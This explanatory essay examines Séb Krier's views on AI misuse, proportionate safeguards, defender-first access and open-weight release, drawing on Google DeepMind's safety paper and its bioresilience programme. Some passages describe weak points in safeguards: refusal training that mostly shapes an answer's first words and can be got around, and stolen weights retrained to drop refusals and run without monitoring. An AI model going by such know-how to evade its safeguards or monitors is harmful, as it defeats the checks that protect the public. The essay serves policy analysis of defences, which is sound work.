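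Most people never learned to filter spam because their email providers did it for them. Small organisations could get similar protection from automatic updates and from cloud companies that run their software. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released a tool that shields Linux systems from attack before a patch is in place (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits*, 2026), but it is too new to judge. Krier's position is personal, but Google also expects things to get worse before they get better. Writing for the company in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk".

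### Why software is not like biology

A hacker faces few of the physical bottlenecks that hold back a would-be bioterrorist. Hackers don't have to master laboratory work, and they can make thousands of attempts in a night and often learn at once which ones worked. A model's score on a realistic hacking test is therefore a better guide to cyber risk than its score on a biology test is to biological risk, and a more capable model can lead to more incidents within months.

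Repair is faster for the same reason, since a patch can be copied as easily as an attack. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, although the backlog of unpatched flaws is still large. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, and then people have to manufacture it and give it to patients one by one. Krier's forecast is therefore reasonable for a phone or browser that updates itself overnight, but much less reassuring for a hospital scanner that nobody can update, because its flaws will last as long as the hospital uses it.

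## The safeguards and policies he considers proportionate

Krier's main proposal on misuse is to use AI to protect those who can't protect themselves, such as a hospital that can't update its scanner. In his essay "Models on the Frontline" (February 2024), he argues for deploying models "to strengthen societal defenses first", according to *Séb Krier — a persona analysis*, an anonymous profile drawn from his posts and essays. The essay discusses deliberate misuse at length, which his posts rarely do, also according to the profile. The profile doesn't list the defences he has in mind or the order in which people should get access.

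Krier may use "first" to mean that defence should be the most important use of AI, which a company can pursue while selling the same model to everyone. Or he may mean that people who protect systems or public health should get a new capability before everyone else, as happened with Mythos. Defender-first access is a much stronger commitment, because a company has to temporarily turn away paying customers and honest researchers, and a one-line summary isn't enough evidence that he supports it.

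Krier relies on societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability can do by strengthening society's defences instead of restricting the capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives a good reason for this approach, which is that developers' choices about safeguards will vary more as more companies build capable models, and an attacker needs only one model without safeguards. Some developers release such models, as the French company Mistral did with some of its own so that users could test their own moderation.

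### The measures he co-signed

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) contains the most detailed set of safeguards that Krier has put his name to. He was willing to sign the paper, but since he is one of 30 authors, it doesn't show which measures he would prioritize.

The process starts with threat modelling, in which analysts describe realistic routes to severe harm, including who might attempt it, what they would need from a model and how much damage they could do. The developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". That comparison makes this a marginal-risk test, the clearest one Krier has signed. It also has the rising-baseline problem, because existing tools include last year's models.

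Next, the developer tests whether a model is near a threshold, using anything from multiple-choice questions to trials of human uplift. Shah and colleagues admit that this is difficult, because someone has to decide what it means to help an amateur "meaningfully", and nobody can ethically test whether an amateur can build a weapon. Testers also have to try about as hard as a motivated attacker would. In one case, researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold with techniques such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step, so less thorough testers would have badly underestimated the model.

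If a model falls short of every threshold, the developer can argue that it is incapable of severe harm and needs no special safeguards. Otherwise the developer adds several layers of protection, starting with training the model to refuse harmful requests. Most of the effect of this training seems to come from changing the first few words of an answer, which may make it easy for a determined user to get around. It is doubtful that training can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, since researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image-recognition systems without solving it. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but it is unclear whether current methods do so, and they may also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

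Monitoring is meant to catch what refusal training misses. Detectors that need little computing power can check every conversation and pass doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. The company can then end the conversation, steer the model towards refusing, or switch the user to a weaker model. Companies can also restrict access by checking customers' identities and intended uses, much as banks do. In one version, everyone can use the model and the company asks for credentials only when someone requests a dangerous capability, so most customers would never notice the check.

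These safeguards fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without monitoring. Shah and colleagues therefore want only a few employees to have access to the weights, and eventually want them encrypted even while the model is running. Testers then attack the safeguards with advantages an outsider wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

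The layer closest to Krier's essay is preparing society. Its examples include looking for new diseases in wastewater, helping power companies patch their systems, and building intrusion detectors that raise fewer false alarms. The paper describes this layer only briefly and doesn't discuss who would pay for it.

The paper is also more cautious than Krier's forecast in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that people will deal with many harms once they become bad enough. Shah and colleagues write that developers can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. The two positions are compatible if Krier's forecast covers harms like spam and the paper's position covers catastrophes, but only the paper makes that distinction. For biological weapons, the paper is probably the better guide to what Krier would support.

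### Better government as a safeguard

In a March 2026 post quoted in the anonymous profile, Krier wrote that if governments drastically improved public institutions, "we could probably also tolerate riskier and more innovative policymaking". He added that anyone who cares about AGI risk should want a competent state. This fits marginal-risk analysis well, though he wasn't writing about weapons. If a health agency detects an outbreak after one week instead of four, fewer people die, so a model that makes an outbreak slightly more likely adds less expected harm.

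Krier also thinks governments should use AI themselves. He argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that courts and regulators couldn't do their jobs well without the internet, and that the same will be true of AI. In April 2026 he listed 14 government processes that AI agents could already improve, including tax returns, permits and decisions about benefits. The connection with misuse is indirect, but a government that has learned to buy and run AI systems for taxes would probably find it easier to do the same for disease surveillance.

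Krier doesn't expect this to happen quickly. On Justified Posteriors he said the public sector would adopt AI agents more slowly than private firms, and that parts of the British and German governments still use fax machines. He noted that Estonia has automated much of its government very well, but that its neighbours haven't rushed to copy it. When someone replied to his list that AI might simply help bureaucracies grow, he agreed this was "a big concern".

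His claim about riskier policy depends on institutions improving first, which hasn't happened yet and by his own account will take a while. It therefore supports relaxing restrictions after that improvement, rather than now in the hope that institutions will catch up.

### Google DeepMind's programme

Krier's employer, Google DeepMind, has since put some of these ideas into practice. Its programme, described in *Our approach to bioresilience* (16 July 2026), is company policy, and Krier isn't named as an author. Google DeepMind and its sister company, the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs, say they advanced more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups in the year before publication.

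The work covers preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. For prevention, the company is adapting its watermark for AI-generated content to biology, which could help firms that make DNA to order recognise risky sequences designed by AI. To detect new outbreaks, it is using an AI agent to make genetic analysis cheaper. For response, it is giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems for designing vaccines, and Isomorphic has a unit ready to work on treatments in an emergency. Most of this is the kind of societal adaptation Krier favours.

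Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that if a model were reaching a critical capability level and the company lacked appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She said no model had yet reached that level.

This rule is stricter than weighing costs and benefits case by case, because it makes no exception for a model that would be very useful. But the company sets the level, runs the tests and decides which safeguards are appropriate. The rule also allows the company to give the model to selected partners, because that counts as a "low-risk" restricted release under Google's safety framework. This makes defender-first access possible, but the company has to choose its partners carefully.

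### When is a safeguard proportionate?

A safeguard is proportionate if the marginal risk it removes outweighs the beneficial use it prevents. Krier hasn't put it that way himself, but Shah and colleagues take a similar position. They want stronger safeguards to begin "at a point where the risk justifies the cost", and ask for careful cost-benefit analysis where safeguards would limit the benefits of AI. Two hard cases are whether models should refuse legitimate biology questions and whether companies should release weights that they can never recall. Krier appears to have said nothing publicly about either, so the rest of this section is an application of the test, not an account of his views.

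In the invented biological attack from the first section, help with planning added 8 expected deaths per attempt, and further help in the laboratory raised that to 26. With five attempts a year, the added deaths would be 40 and 130. Suppose that refusing all advanced questions about viruses would prevent half of these deaths, but would also lead to 30 deaths a year by delaying research. Exempting researchers whose identity and employer the company has checked would prevent 45% of the deaths from attacks and reduce the deaths from delayed research to 3 a year.

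| Policy | Deaths prevented: model helps with planning | Deaths prevented: model also helps in the laboratory | Lives lost to delayed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 | 65 | 30 |
| Refuse everyone except vetted researchers | 18 | 58.5 | 3 |

Refusing everyone fails the test for the first model and passes it for the second, but in both cases it is a worse policy than refusing everyone except vetted researchers. Even with the more dangerous model, refusing the researchers as well would prevent only 6.5 more deaths and lead to 27 others. A company should therefore compare a safeguard with the best alternative as well as with doing nothing.

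Vetting has weaknesses that the table leaves out. It favours people at well-known institutions over students, independent scientists and researchers in poorer countries. It is also least effective against the people Moulange worries about most, because a trained biologist with bad intentions may have excellent credentials. The company would still need to monitor approved users.

Releasing weights is harder to judge than setting a filter, because a company can quickly relax a filter that refuses too many questions but can't take back released weights. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that many of the ways to fix a problem disappear once weights are public. An interview on Yascha Mounk's podcast includes the blunter argument that open-weight models are "ridiculously dangerous" because nobody can recall them if someone uses one to attack infrastructure. When the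 risk is uncertain, this is a reason to wait, since a company can release the weights later.

The main argument against withholding a model's weights is that it prevents little if an equally capable model is already public, while researchers lose the chance to inspect and adapt the withheld one. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by training on those models' outputs. If that continues, withholding weights mostly delays access to similar capabilities, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

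Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, thinks openness is almost always good but makes an exception for technology that can also do serious harm, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a summary posted on an online forum. As a compromise, he suggests that companies might release only models that are about a year behind the frontier. That would give a developer a year to see how people misuse the closed version before making a release it can't reverse. But a model that is dangerous today will be just as capable in a year, so the delay helps only if defences improve in the meantime. A proportionate rule would make release depend on the model's capabilities and the state of those defences, whatever the model's age.

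### Too little defence, or too much restriction?

Some critics think defence-first plans are oversold. Moulange points out that an attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them and may need to produce billions of vaccine doses. A technology that helps both sides equally therefore isn't enough. Defenders have far more money and can mostly work in the open, but that helps only if someone spends the money on defence. Google DeepMind's 15 partnerships are a start, though the number doesn't show how much sooner anyone would detect an outbreak.

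The same problem exists in cybersecurity, where defenders have already had a head start. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access with the Covid-19 lockdowns, which bought time to make and distribute vaccines. They argue that defenders will waste the time unless someone works out which flaws matter most and gets the fixes to those who need them. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests they are right. The Washington think tank CSIS likewise warns in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that attackers will pull ahead if defenders keep working at human speed.

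Other critics think the restrictions do harm. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed as long as they wait for the best tools, while attackers carry on. Restrictions also don't stop every attacker. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

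This second criticism is strong against a blanket restriction but weaker against defender-first access, which is meant to get tools to defenders early. But somebody still has to decide who counts as a defender. Aspen Digital wants companies to publish their access rules, including who is eligible, instead of choosing partners case by case. A firm that maintains software for small hospitals could then apply without waiting for an invitation. Aspen also warns against releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, so early access should come with help using the tools.

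Both groups of critics want defenders to have better tools soon, and they disagree mainly about how long everyone else should wait for them. A short delay is easier to justify for software than for biology, because a few months isn't long enough to build vaccine factories or a surveillance network.

### Does his job undermine his argument?

Krier works for a company that earns money when people use its models, and it would lose customers under strict rules. His views lean the way you'd expect given that. According to the anonymous profile, he rated the urgency of AGI governance at 5.5 out of 10 in 2024, and thinks AI policy should be part of a broader effort to promote growth and simplify regulation. A sceptic could reasonably say he'd be unlikely to keep his job if he campaigned for his employer to stop releasing models.

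The usual reply is that an argument should be judged on its premises, whoever makes it. Anyone can check whether novices with AI models did better in the laboratory, or whether maintainers are patching flaws fast enough, and the results don't depend on who employs Krier. His politics may explain his views just as well as his job does, since he told Justified Posteriors that his bias is towards classical liberalism and maximising freedom.

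Light restrictions also don't always benefit a laboratory. Google would probably benefit from strict limits on open weights, because they would hold back competitors who give their models away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hassabis and the heads of several rival laboratories signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. Signing a letter is easy, but this one shows that companies sometimes ask for more safeguards.

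The reply is weaker when outsiders can't check the premises. King's statement that no Google model has reached a critical level rests on the company's own tests, and people have good reason to want an independent body to repeat them. The reply also doesn't address what an employee leaves out. Krier said on the podcast that his employer seems "fine with it so far" when he publishes his own opinions, but that doesn't show which opinions he would hesitate to publish. His silence on biology refusals and open weights may reflect his interests, since he writes about whatever makes him curious. But these are two of the questions on which his employer has the most at stake, and readers can't assess his reasoning on them.
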